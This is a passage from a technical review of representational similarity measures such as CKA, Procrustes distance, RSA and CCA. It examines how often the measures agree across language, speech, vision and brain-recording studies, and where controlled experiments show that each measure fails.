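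The study used Procrustes distance, Jaccard similarity, aligned cosine similarity and the norm difference. Aligned cosine similarity rotates one representation onto the other, as Procrustes distance does, and then averages the cosine of the angle between matching rows. The norm difference is computed by making a table of the cosines between inputs for each network and taking the Frobenius norm of the difference between the tables. All four measures are unchanged by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, and none is unchanged by every invertible linear map. Yet their average agreement was only 0.35 on Winogrande and 0.65 on HumanEval.

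If measures disagreed only because they ignore different transformations, these four should have ranked the pairs almost identically. Their invariances do differ slightly, since a cosine ignores the length of each input's activation vector and Procrustes distance does not, but the results for Falcon suggest that this isn't the explanation. On Winogrande, Falcon stood out as unlike the other models under Procrustes distance and Jaccard similarity, whereas GPT-J and OPT stood out more under aligned cosine similarity and the norm difference. Jaccard similarity and the norm difference are both computed from the same table of cosines, so any change to a network that preserves its table preserves both scores. Their disagreement about Falcon must therefore come from how they use the table.

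The norm difference sums the squared changes in every cosine, while Jaccard similarity depends only on which few cosines in each row are largest. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on every input, and the other neurons' activations form a vector of length at most 1. Every cosine then lies between 0.98 and 1, so a second network could rearrange the small activations completely without changing any cosine by more than 0.02. The norm difference would be small for the size of the table of cosines, but every input could have new nearest neighbours.

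Klabunde and colleagues suspect a similar cause, noting that a few dimensions with a high mean and variance can mask differences in all the others when a measure relies on cosines. The high means can't fully explain the results, though, because the results were similar when the researchers centred the activations, which removes the means.

They also warn that they had fewer prompts than dimensions. With so few prompts, a rotation can fit partly by chance, which inflates the scores of the two measures that align representations. This could cause some of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain Falcon's result either, since Falcon stood out on only one of those two measures.

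Changing the prompts changed the rankings about as much as changing the measure did. Scores on Winogrande and HumanEval had an average correlation of only 0.34. GPT-J, for example, had a Procrustes score similar to the other models' on Winogrande but stood out as dissimilar on HumanEval. Procrustes distance and the norm difference also gave different patterns on Winogrande but very similar ones on HumanEval. How much two measures disagree therefore depends on where the networks differ, which changes with the input text. These results come from a 2023 comparison of 11 models of one size and should not serve as an estimate for current models.

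### How the pool of networks affects agreement

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, ranked 27 representations of speech by how closely each one matches the acoustics of vowels. Phoneticians place vowels on a plane using the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which standard signal processing can recover from a recording. For each of 15 languages, they averaged a model's activations over all the instances of each vowel category, giving one row per category. They then used RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance to score how well these rows match the vowels' positions on the plane. Each representation's final score under a measure is its median over the languages. Agreement between two measures is the correlation between their lists of 27 scores, not between scores for pairs of models.

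Twelve of the 27 representations come from trained audio models and four from signal processing without learning. The other 11 are controls, which Khaous and Wisniewski expected to do badly. Nine of these come from speech networks with random weights, and two from a vision model that received the sound as pictures at two frame rates.

Over all 27 representations, agreement between the three measures ranged from 0.94 to 0.97. Without the controls, it fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. CKA changed the order of the trained models most, placing an audio codec and a model trained on music higher and a supervised speech encoder lower. The lower figures are more relevant to choosing between trained models, since random networks are already known to be poor models of speech.

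A little arithmetic shows why the controls raise the correlation so much. Suppose a list splits into two groups with shares $p$ and $q$ of the items, and both measures put every item of one group above every item of the other. If the measures agree at $\rho_p$ and $\rho_q$ within the groups, their agreement over the whole list is

$$\rho_S\approx 3pq+p^3\rho_p+q^3\rho_q$$

The weights add up to $(p+q)^3$, which is 1. The term $3pq$ comes from the split itself, because the average ranks of the two groups are half the list apart no matter how each measure orders the items inside them. With two groups of equal size, agreement is 0.75 even when the orders inside the groups are unrelated.

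CKA and Procrustes agreed at 0.78 on the 16 representations that were not controls, and at 0.94 when the 11 controls were included. If both measures scored every control below the other representations, that split would contribute 0.72 to the overall agreement. The formula would then give a total of 0.89 if the two measures did not agree at all about the order of the controls, and 0.95 if they agreed perfectly. The split could therefore account for nearly all of the rise from 0.78 to 0.94.

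The formula also applies to lists of model pairs. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and each model is in 10 of them. If two measures rank one outlier's 10 pairs last and their rankings are otherwise unrelated, their correlation is 0.45. Klabunde and colleagues describe StableLM Alpha as relatively dissimilar to all the other models on Winogrande, but the mean agreement between measures on that dataset was only 0.35. Either some of the measures did not rank its pairs last, or they ordered the remaining pairs in partly opposite ways.

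On HumanEval, OpenLlama, OPT and the Python version of CodeLlama all looked unlike the other models. At least one of these three appears in 33 of the 78 pairs. If every measure ranked those 33 pairs as the least similar, the correlation between measures would be 0.73 even with no agreement on the order within the 33 pairs or within the other 45. The higher agreement on HumanEval may therefore reflect a larger number of outlying models rather than closer agreement on the finer differences.

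Adding extreme networks to a pool raises agreement between two measures only if both measures rate them as extreme. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compares 19 vision networks, some trained and some not. On images whose shape suggests one object and whose texture suggests another, Procrustes distance clearly separated the trained networks from the untrained ones. Linear predictivity did not noticeably separate them, and soft matching, which pairs up individual neurons, was better than the other measures at separating convolutional networks from transformers. Adding untrained networks to a pool would probably make Procrustes distance and linear predictivity agree less, because Procrustes distance would rank the new pairs at the bottom and linear predictivity would scatter them through the list.

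Averaging over many datasets can also hide disagreement. Across the 16 representations, the correlation between RSA and Procrustes distance was 0.64 in English alone, compared with 0.91 for the medians over 15 languages. The other two correlations barely changed, so greater noise in a single language probably doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that Khaous and Wisniewski reduced each representation to two dimensions, to match the vowel plane, before computing Procrustes distance. Whatever the reduction removed could not affect that score, but it could still affect RSA, which used distances in the full space.

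These values are also less certain than two decimal places suggest. For RSA and CKA on the 16 representations, the 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.96. Khaous and Wisniewski obtained it by resampling the languages, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of these 16 representations.

### How the choice of inputs affects the result

Khaous and Wisniewski mainly argue that the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of measure. They tested this on the gap between pre-trained audio models and spectral features, which are simple descriptions of sound computed without learning. To compare the gap across measures, they expressed it as a percentage of the distance between a random network's typical score and a perfect score. The gap was 9.4% under RSA, 8.7% under linear CKA and 6.7% under Procrustes distance. The measures had looked much further apart on the raw gaps, which ranged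 from 0.047 down to 0.012.

They then varied the vowel categories, drawing 500 random subsets of each of several sizes from the 28 English categories in their data. The number of categories made almost no difference to the average gap between a trained model and a spectral baseline, which was 0.055 with five categories and 0.059 with all 28. However, two researchers who each picked five categories at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average.

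Even with 14 categories, moving from a draw at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the gap between the two groups of models by 10.7 percentage points on the same scale, about four times the difference between RSA and Procrustes distance. The comparison is slightly uneven because the draws use only English, while the figures for the measures cover all 15 languages. Random subsets are also more varied than those a phonetician would choose. When Khaous and Wisniewski kept only draws about as spread out over the vowel plane as the inventories of real languages, the variation at five categories fell by 22% but was still twice the size of the gap.

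Rankings held up better than gaps. The table gives the rank correlation between the orders before and after each change, using English only:

| Change | All 27 representations | 16 without controls |
|---|---|---|
| A new draw of 20 categories | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| A new draw of 14 categories | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Procrustes distance instead of RSA | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| A new draw of 5 categories | 0.54 | 0.31 |

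Changing the categories changed the ranking more than changing the measure did, but only when there were very few categories. Five is realistic, since Spanish, Mandarin and Polish have inventories of about that size. Five categories give only ten distances to rank, so the RSA score can change only in steps of 0.012, and some models tie.

The comparison overstates how much more the ranking depends on the measure than on the choice of categories, for two reasons. First, large draws overlap. Two draws of 20 from the 28 categories share about half of their category pairs, compared with a quarter for draws of 14 and under 3% for draws of five, so some of the stability at 20 categories comes from reusing the same inputs. Second, RSA and Procrustes distance were the two measures that agreed least in English. RSA and CKA agreed at 0.86, so switching between them changed the ranking about as much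 as drawing a new set of 14 categories.

Merging categories also raises some models' scores more than others'. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the scores of the six weakest representations rose by 0.12 on average, and those of the six strongest by 0.03. The lead of a strong self-supervised model over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. A researcher who merged categories because the fine distinctions seemed unreliable would therefore make weak models look better, even while using the same measure.

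The ranking from RSA also depended on the choice of distance. Across the 27 representations, the rankings from Euclidean and cosine distance correlated at 0.93, slightly below the 0.97 between RSA and CKA. The intervals overlap, so these results don't show that the two versions of RSA differ more than RSA and CKA do.

These sizes may not carry over to most comparisons of networks, which use hundreds or thousands of rows, each for one image or sentence. Replacing 1,000 random photographs with another 1,000 from the same collection should change much less than replacing five vowels with five others. But when Klabunde and colleagues changed the kind of input, from questions about sentences to programming problems, the ranking of model pairs changed almost completely.

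### Vision networks under seven measures

Comparing more networks gives a better idea of which measures produce similar results. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared the next-to-last layers of 35 vision networks, all trained on the ImageNet-1k photographs. They scored all 595 pairs with RSA, linear CKA, SVCCA, PWCCA, Procrustes alignment, linear predictivity and soft matching. Soft matching lets a neuron divide its weight among several neurons in the other network, so it works for layers of different widths. They repeated the comparison on four sets of images.

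Wu and colleagues measured agreement between the similarity measures using Pearson rather than Spearman correlation. RSA, linear CKA and soft matching agreed strongly with one another. SVCCA and PWCCA also agreed strongly with each other, but less with the rest. Procrustes alignment and linear predictivity showed moderate agreement.

Some of this pattern follows from the formulas. RSA and CKA are closely related, and SVCCA and PWCCA both average canonical correlations. Soft matching's position is harder to predict. Rotating one network's activations changes the soft matching score but not CKA, yet the two measures ordered the pairs in much the same way. Klabunde and colleagues had already found measures that disagree despite ignoring the same transformations, so the invariances of two measures are a poor guide to whether they will rank trained networks alike.

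The result for Procrustes alignment may not hold for Procrustes distance. After finding the best rotation, Wu and colleagues computed the average correlation between matching neurons, on images they had not used to find the rotation, instead of the remaining distance. This score gives every neuron equal weight, whereas Procrustes distance gives little weight to neurons whose activations barely vary. They used the same kind of score for soft matching, which still agreed with RSA and CKA, so the choice of score can't explain the whole pattern.

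The grouping of the networks could raise agreement between measures. Wu and colleagues sorted the 35 networks into six families by architecture and training method, and 125 of the 595 pairs are within a family. If two measures agreed only that these pairs are more alike than the others, the formula for a split list gives a rank correlation of 0.50. One family of 14 supervised convolutional networks accounts for 91 of the 125 pairs, so agreement within the other five families has little influence on the overall correlation.

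The choice of layer also matters. For each measure, Wu and colleagues correlated the network pairs' scores across three depths. Soft matching gave some of the most consistent scores, while CKA and the CCA measures were less stable. Agreement at the next-to-last layer therefore does not guarantee agreement halfway through the network.

### Rankings against brain recordings

Neuroscientists use many of the same measures to judge which network is most like the brain. Soni and colleagues state their finding in the title of a 2024 preprint, *Conclusions about neural network to brain alignment are profoundly impacted by the similarity measure*. Wu and colleagues cite it as evidence that different measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about which systems are alike.

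Published trends also differ, and *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* collects several of them. Scores on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares vision networks with primate brains and behaviour, rise with a network's accuracy on ImageNet and then level off. One group using RSA found that more complex models matched human brain activity less well, and another found that neither scale nor architecture significantly improved the match with human judgements of similarity. The contrast is only suggestive, because these researchers also used different networks and different human data.

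The lowest agreement value in this literature has the same problem. In *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) examined 80 vision models with complete results on 69 scores of likeness to humans or other primates, and found an average rank correlation of 0.198 between the scores. But each score combines a formula with a dataset. Some compare activations with recordings from a particular visual area, and others test whether a model makes mistakes on the same images as people do. Behavioural scores that used the same dataset correlated strongly, so much of the low average probably comes from the data and not from the formulas. The 0.198 therefore can't be compared with the 0.35 for language models as if both described the effect of changing the measure.

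Averaging all the scores, as Brain-Score does, still requires choosing how to combine them, and Ahlert and colleagues show that this choice affects the ranking. Behavioural scores vary more between models than neural scores do, so they dominated the average, and the two best models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural scores. The original ranking correlated at 0.92 with one made by putting the scores on a common scale before averaging, but at only 0.47 with one made by averaging each model's ranks.

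### What a difference in rankings leaves open

The published values are hard to compare directly because researchers ranked different things and used different measures. In the table, "Mean" marks an average over all pairs of measures, and the other values are for the two measures named.

| Source | Items ranked | Inputs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klabunde and colleagues | 55 pairs of language models | Winogrande | Mean of four measures: 0.35 |
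| Klabunde and colleagues | 78 pairs of language models | HumanEval | Mean of four measures: 0.65 |
| Khaous and Wisniewski | 27 speech representations | Vowels, 15 languages | RSA and CKA: 0.97; RSA and Procrustes: 0.97; CKA and Procrustes: 0.94 |
| Khaous and Wisniewski | 16 speech representations, no controls | Vowels, 15 languages | RSA and CKA: 0.87; RSA and Procrustes: 0.91; CKA and Procrustes: 0.78 |
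| Khaous and Wisniewski | 27 speech representations | Vowels, English | RSA and Procrustes: 0.87 |
| Khaous and Wisniewski | 16 speech representations, no controls | Vowels, English | RSA and CKA: 0.86; RSA and Procrustes: 0.64; CKA and Procrustes: 0.79 |
| Ahlert and colleagues | 80 vision models | Brain recordings and behaviour | Mean of 69 scores: 0.20 (data also differ) |

Two measures can correlate weakly because they respond to different properties or because one of them is faulty, and these numbers can't be used to tell which is the case or which measure is right. Ahlert and colleagues acknowledge this about their own result. If all 69 scores are sound, then likeness to humans has several dimensions, but errors in method could also have produced the inconsistencies.

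High agreement between measures doesn't show that they are valid. RSA and CKA are so closely related that a network with a misleading score on one will often have a misleading score on the other. Any two measures also use the same activations, so a badly chosen layer or set of inputs affects both.

An independent reference such as the vowel plane is of limited help when measures disagree. Khaous and Wisniewski compared the plane with itself as a check, and it scored 1.00 under all three measures. The measures therefore differ only in how much they lower the score for each kind of imperfection. One representation might put a single vowel far from its proper place, and another might shift every vowel slightly. The positions of the vowels don't determine which is the worse match, so a researcher has to decide based on the purpose of the comparison.

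Repeatability also doesn't show that a ranking is correct. Khaous and Wisniewski split the recordings in half and found that the two halves gave almost the same vowel distances, with a median reliability of 0.997. As they point out, software that made the same mistake about a resonance every time would look just as reliable. Likewise, a similarity measure could return the same wrong ranking on every new sample of inputs. To show that a ranking is wrong, a researcher needs cases whose correct order doesn't depend on any of the measures, such as a network and two copies of it, one lightly damaged and one badly damaged.

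## Experiments that change a representation in a known way

Researchers can test a similarity measure by damaging a copy of a layer, moving some of its inputs, or training one architecture twice from different seeds. They then know, or have good reason to expect, which representations should be closest, and can check whether the measure scores them as closest. An unexpected result isn't always a fault in the measure, because its designers may have wanted it to ignore the change. It becomes a validity problem when someone cites the score as evidence about the property that changed.

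### Matching layers across seeds

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA by using it to match layers between networks. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they used CKA to find the most similar layer of another copy, and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. They repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, and they recorded activations at four points in every sublayer.

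| Measure | Correct matches, convolutional networks | Correct matches, Transformers (lowest and highest of four points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% to 95.6% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel (0.4 of the median distance) | 99.1% | 89.1% to 98.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% to 83.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% to 96.1% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% | 75.9% to 89.5% |
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 85.3% to 94.9% |

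Without its output layer, the convolutional network has nine layers, so picking one at random would be right about 11% of the time. PWCCA and SVCCA did no better than that. Mean CCA did much worse, which means it consistently gave certain wrong layers the highest scores. The likely reason is that CCA scores rise as a layer's width approaches the number of inputs, and this network's early layers are far wider than its late ones.

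The Transformer results support this explanation. All the sublayers had the same width, there were 75,804 tokens, and every measure did far better than guessing. PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The convolutional results therefore show a validity problem in using CCA measures to match layers of very unequal width, but they don't show that CCA cannot match layers at all. The convolutional results are better known, and they still influenced later practice. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) cites CKA's success at matching layers, and the failure of other measures, when it adopts linear CKA.

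Normalisation matters a great deal here. Linear CKA divides by the sizes of the two tables of inner products. Without that division it becomes linear HSIC, which identified the right layer only 22.2% of the time. A layer with large activations can have a high HSIC with every other layer.

Kornblith and colleagues also found that attention and feed-forward sublayers in the Transformers differ in the scale of their features, and that this difference recurs across seeds. After the step that rescales each feature, CKA shows an alternating pattern between the two kinds of sublayer. CCA cannot detect the difference in scale, so it gives exactly the same scores before and after the step. A user of CCA can reply that the next layer could undo the rescaling, as it could any invertible linear map, but must then give up any claim about how strongly the network expresses each feature.

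Passing the test is also fairly weak evidence that a measure ranks networks well. A measure passes if its highest score falls at the right depth, even if it orders pairs of different networks poorly.

### Deleting components from BERT

In the 2021 BERT comparison, PWCCA gave a larger distance between layer 7 of two networks trained from different seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. Linear CKA did not. Procrustes distance fell in between, distinguishing a change of seed from a change of depth only when the layers were four or five apart. Ding and colleagues initially interpreted the PWCCA result as a fault in the measure, because networks that differ only in seed make very similar predictions on ordinary data.

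CKA did badly in their second test. They took the last layer of BERT base and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. At each step they measured the distance to the intact layer and trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses only the remaining activations, to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable by a given measure once this distance exceeded the measure's average distance between two seeds.

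| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe scored 80% on the intact layer, and guessing gives 50%. By the time CKA detected the damage, about 23 of the 768 components were left and the probe's accuracy had fallen more than halfway to 50%. PWCCA detected the loss first, even though it places different seeds far apart, which if anything raised its threshold for detection.

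CKA behaves this way by design, since it weights components by the square of their variance. But this means a high CKA doesn't establish that two layers hold the same information. Two layers can be as similar under CKA as two BERT models trained with different random seeds, even when one layer lacks much of the information a classifier needs.

A defender of CKA can object that a freshly trained probe can amplify a low-variance direction that BERT's own later computations may never use, so the drop in accuracy shows that the small components contain information about sentiment, not that the network relies on it. I think this is the best reply available, but it needs evidence about what the network uses, which the CKA score doesn't provide.

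### Comparing scores with behaviour

Different measures failed the two tests, so Ding and colleagues built a larger set of comparisons. They collected representations that differ in seed, layer or number of deleted components, and used the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For every other representation, they computed its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy difference is high if a measure assigns larger distances to representations whose accuracy differs more from the reference.

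| What varies | Accuracy used | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer, BERT base | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed and layer, BERT base | Probe: sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components, BERT base | Probe: sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT base | Misleading sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
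| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT medium | Antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT medium | Numerical test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Seed and layer, ResNet-14 | Probe: CIFAR-100 images | 0.485 | 0.507 | not computed |
| Seed and layer, ResNet-14 | Probe: house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | not computed |
| Seed, ResNet-14 | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | not computed |

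PWCCA has no values for the image networks because their layers have more neurons than there were inputs. In the other rows, CKA does best when depth varies and PWCCA does best when components are removed, while Procrustes distance is always close to the best measure. This consistency is a good reason to report Procrustes distance alongside CKA, but it is weaker evidence that Procrustes rankings are right in general, because the comparisons cover only a few architectures and kinds of change.

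CKA scores only 0.751 in the deletion row, even though it orders damaged copies of one network correctly. Each further deletion lowers a layer's CKA with its intact original, just as it lowers Procrustes similarity. The shortfall must come largely from the other nine networks in the set. Their CKA with the reference hardly changes until few components remain, so until then differences between seeds decide the order. In the last layer, the gap is wider than average, with CKA at 0.766, Procrustes distance at 0.932 and PWCCA at 0.955.

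All the measures failed on the antonym test, the numerical test and the corrupted images. The average for the corrupted images combines correlations under Procrustes distance that range from −0.225 for changes in contrast to 0.171 for one type of noise. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied too little between these networks, or that variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together is harder to account for. Given these results, a high similarity score can't be cited as evidence that two networks will be equally accurate on unusual inputs, though none of the formulas was designed to predict such accuracy.

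### When a change of seed matters

Ding and colleagues changed their view of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds because of the HANS row. HANS contains pairs of sentences that share their words, but the first doesn't imply the second, so a network that relies on word overlap gets them wrong. The row uses 100 networks that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT with different seeds. The networks perform about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the HANS pairs ranges from 0 to nearly 60%.

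Ding and colleagues computed the distances only on ordinary sentences, but the distances still correlated with the differences on HANS. Some of the variation between seeds that had looked like noise therefore reflects a real difference in how the networks generalise, which a measure that treated all seeds as equivalent would not detect.

This only partly restores confidence in PWCCA. The layer 7 comparison used networks with different pretraining seeds, whereas the HANS networks share one pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning. When both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, PWCCA's correlations fell to 0.204 and 0.031. The large distance PWCCA gives between networks with different pretraining seeds may still come mostly from noise in small components, which is Ding and colleagues' explanation.

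How the measures compare also depends on the layer. At layer 7 they were nearly equal, with CKA correlating with the HANS differences at 0.658 and both Procrustes distance and PWCCA at 0.647. At layer 12, the last layer, CKA's correlation fell to 0.192, well below 0.465 for Procrustes distance and 0.574 for PWCCA.

### Moving some of the inputs

Deletion shows that CKA can stay high when a layer loses information. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed the opposite: CKA can collapse when a layer keeps nearly everything a classifier needs. Their transformation copies a representation, leaves some of the inputs where they are, and shifts all the others by the same distance $c$ in the same direction. If $s$ is the share of inputs left in place, $\bar x_S$ is their mean activation vector, and the original representation is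 centred, then

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{d},\qquad d=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimension $d$ equals the number of components if they all have the same variance, and approaches 1 if a single component dominates. The limit doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. When $c$ is large, the inner products in the shifted copy depend almost entirely on which of the two groups each input belongs to, so CKA measures how much of the original table of inner products this grouping accounts for.

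Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. The points within each cube kept their positions relative to one another, and a flat boundary still separated the cubes, but linear CKA between the original and altered sets soon fell below 0.2.

Procrustes similarity is not immune to the same shift. Putting this design into the formulas, with the shift at right angles to the line between the cubes, gives:

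| Distance moved | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Limit | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Two points in the same cube are typically about 13 apart, so a shift of 10 is modest. It adds one component with 23% of the total variance, which is enough to lower CKA sharply because every other component has very little variance. Procrustes similarity starts to fall at larger shifts but ends up lower than CKA. Davari and colleagues recommend Procrustes as a supplement to CKA, which makes sense for moderate shifts but doesn't remove the problem, because large shifts lower both measures.

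One version of CKA, using an RBF kernel whose width is 0.2 times the median distance, gave a score that didn't change, but probably only because the kernel was too narrow to capture how the points were arranged. In the original cubes, almost all pairs of points are about five kernel widths apart, so the kernel gives each pair a similarity of about 0.000004. The table of similarities then contains little more than each input's similarity to itself, and two such tables match even if the representations are unrelated.

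The effect also appears in real activations. Davari and colleagues recorded a CIFAR-10 network's activations for 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output, then shifted those of one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted versions fell to almost zero, although the same linear classifier could still sort both with more than 90% accuracy. Such a shift has no effect on a later layer's output if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift.

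Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, repeated the test with two separated clouds of points. CKA was again low, SVCCA stayed at its maximum, and scores based on nearest neighbours settled at a steady, higher value. Islam et al. count CKA's result as a failure because the topology hasn't changed, although the distances between the two groups did change and CKA is supposed to follow distances. A low CKA score is therefore good evidence that two networks place classes at different distances, but poor evidence that they separate the classes differently.

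### A few dominant inputs or neurons

The theorem also covers the extreme case where only one input moves. The share $s/(1-s)$ is then about $1/n$. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 25 and an input of typical length, CKA tends to 0.0005 as that input moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 stay where they were.

However, the input has to move a long way. With the same numbers and a shift in a direction the layer doesn't otherwise use, CKA falls to one half only when the input moves about 59 times the typical distance from the mean. Davari and colleagues also needed large shifts in their CIFAR-10 network. Networks apparently produce such inputs on their own, so the effect can matter in practice.

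Researchers who plot CKA between every two layers of a very wide or deep network often find a large block of later layers that all look alike. According to Davari and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues traced this block in 2022 to a few dominant inputs with shared characteristics. Islam and colleagues found the block in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, and it disappeared when they restricted the comparison to each input's nearest neighbours. The high CKA was accurate for the whole table of activations, where a few very large entries did agree, but it was misleading as evidence that the layers treat a typical image in the same way. Researchers could check for this with little computation by removing the inputs with the largest activations and recomputing CKA.

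A dominant component can also keep CKA high, as the comparison of A and D showed, and it needn't hold most of the variance. Suppose two layers share one pattern that holds 20% of the variance in each, and each layer spreads the rest evenly over 100 components unrelated to the other layer's. CKA is then 0.86 and Procrustes similarity is 0.20. The CKA score may be enough for a user who wants to know whether the strongest signal agrees, but it doesn't mean that the layers mostly match.

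Cosine-based scores are less sensitive to extreme inputs because they scale each input's representation to unit length. A single extreme input can then affect only its own row and column of the similarity table, or about 0.02% of the entries when there are 10,000 inputs. This scaling doesn't protect against extreme neurons, which Klabunde and colleagues suspected were masking differences between their language models.

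### Training a network towards a chosen score

Davari and colleagues also asked whether ordinary training could change CKA while preserving a network's outputs. They started from a trained CIFAR-10 network $f_{\theta^*}$ and minimised a sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{distill}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(X),f_\theta(X)\big)+\gamma\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\big(M_{ij}-M_{ij}^{\text{target}}\big)$$

The first term keeps the new outputs close to the old ones. In the second term, $M_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$, and the target can be any pattern the researchers choose. They adjusted the weight $\gamma$ during training, lowering it whenever accuracy on held-out images fell too far.

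Davari and colleagues trained a network that was 85.9% accurate to make all its layers similar to one another under linear CKA, after which it was 85.5% accurate. When they trained it to make the layers dissimilar instead, it was 85.4% accurate. With an RBF kernel, accuracy was 85.4% for similar layers and 84.3% for dissimilar ones. They also produced networks whose CKA maps look like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In another experiment, they trained wider ResNet-34 networks until their CKA maps nearly matched that of a thin one, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

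In one of the altered networks, training had moved part of a single class far away from everything else. This is the same kind of shift as in the theorem, although the optimiser was not set up to produce it.

These results show that a CKA map can't serve on its own as evidence about what a network does. The layers did change during the extra training, so the results don't show that CKA was wrong about them. Two networks that classify equally well may also compute differently, and so may deserve a low similarity score. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on earlier work with CKA, since these transformations may never arise in many applications. Their warning applies most to downloaded models whose training nobody has documented or controlled.

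High scores also need careful interpretation. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and one not trained at all. Early layers had fairly high CKA across the three, even though their filters looked very different and their features weren't equally useful for linear probing. A random filter can preserve many of the distances between images, so the high scores may accurately reflect similar distances, but they don't show that the networks learned equally useful features.

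### Recurrent networks and brain recordings

In 2024, Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on tasks that monkeys had performed while researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex or the frontal eye field. The monkeys had to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots and ignore the other. Cloos and colleagues used three network architectures and tried three nonlinearities with each.

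The measures disagreed about which networks most resembled the recordings and about whether the networks did well at all compared with two baselines. The first baseline splits the recorded neurons into two groups and compares them. The second is a copy of the recordings that keeps each neuron's average course over time but erases every difference between experimental conditions. A network that scores below the second baseline resembles the recordings less than a copy with no information about the task, so disagreement here is more serious than disagreement about the order of two good models. It still doesn't show which measure is wrong, because nobody knows the true order of the networks.

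Cloos and colleagues came closer to a test with a known answer by optimising random noise to resemble a neural recording. At each stage, they checked how well a decoder could recover a task variable from the noise. For the prefrontal recordings, the similarity score at which the noise carried about 90% of the decodable information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. The threshold also varied between datasets for the same measure. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 could be good for the prefrontal recordings, but the score had to exceed 0.8 for the frontal eye field. A fixed cut-off for similarity, such as 0.8, therefore has no general justification.

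Ordinary linear regression had the same weakness as CKA on recordings from the frontal eye field. Even when noise was optimised to score near 1 against the real recordings, task variables could never be decoded from it as accurately as from the recordings. Regularising the regression and testing it on held-out conditions didn't reliably fix this. A high score therefore isn't proof that a model encodes a task variable as the brain does, and researchers who make that claim should decode the variable directly.

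Results from optimised noise may not generalise to trained networks. A recurrent network trained on the task has to represent the relevant variable, whereas the optimisation could produce data that no such network would. The experiment shows that data can score highly while lacking task information, but not that this is common among trained models. Some optimised datasets allowed better decoding than the recordings they imitated. Cloos and colleagues suspected that the optimisation had removed noise, but deleting small components from the recordings didn't reproduce the improvement, and they leave its cause open.

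## False similarity from small samples, wide layers and layer search

The weaknesses that appeared when researchers deleted components or shifted inputs would remain even with unlimited data, but other errors come from estimating similarity on a small sample. Researchers usually record a network's responses to a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, and with so few, two unrelated wide layers can score higher than two related narrow ones. This error is much larger for some measures than for others, so two measures can rank networks differently on a small sample even if they would rank them identically on a large one.

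### More neurons than inputs

False similarity is most severe for measures that ignore every invertible linear map, such as mean CCA. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure cannot distinguish between representations of the same width once that width is at least the number of inputs. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ both have $n$ rows, $p$ columns and rank $n$. Then some invertible matrix $A$ satisfies $XA=Y$. Because the measure ignores $A$, $X$ and $Y$ must get the same score when compared with any third representation.

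Centring removes one dimension, so the problem starts at $n-1$ neurons. With three inputs and two neurons, for example, the centred activations are the corners of a triangle centred on the origin, and a linear map can turn any such triangle into any other.

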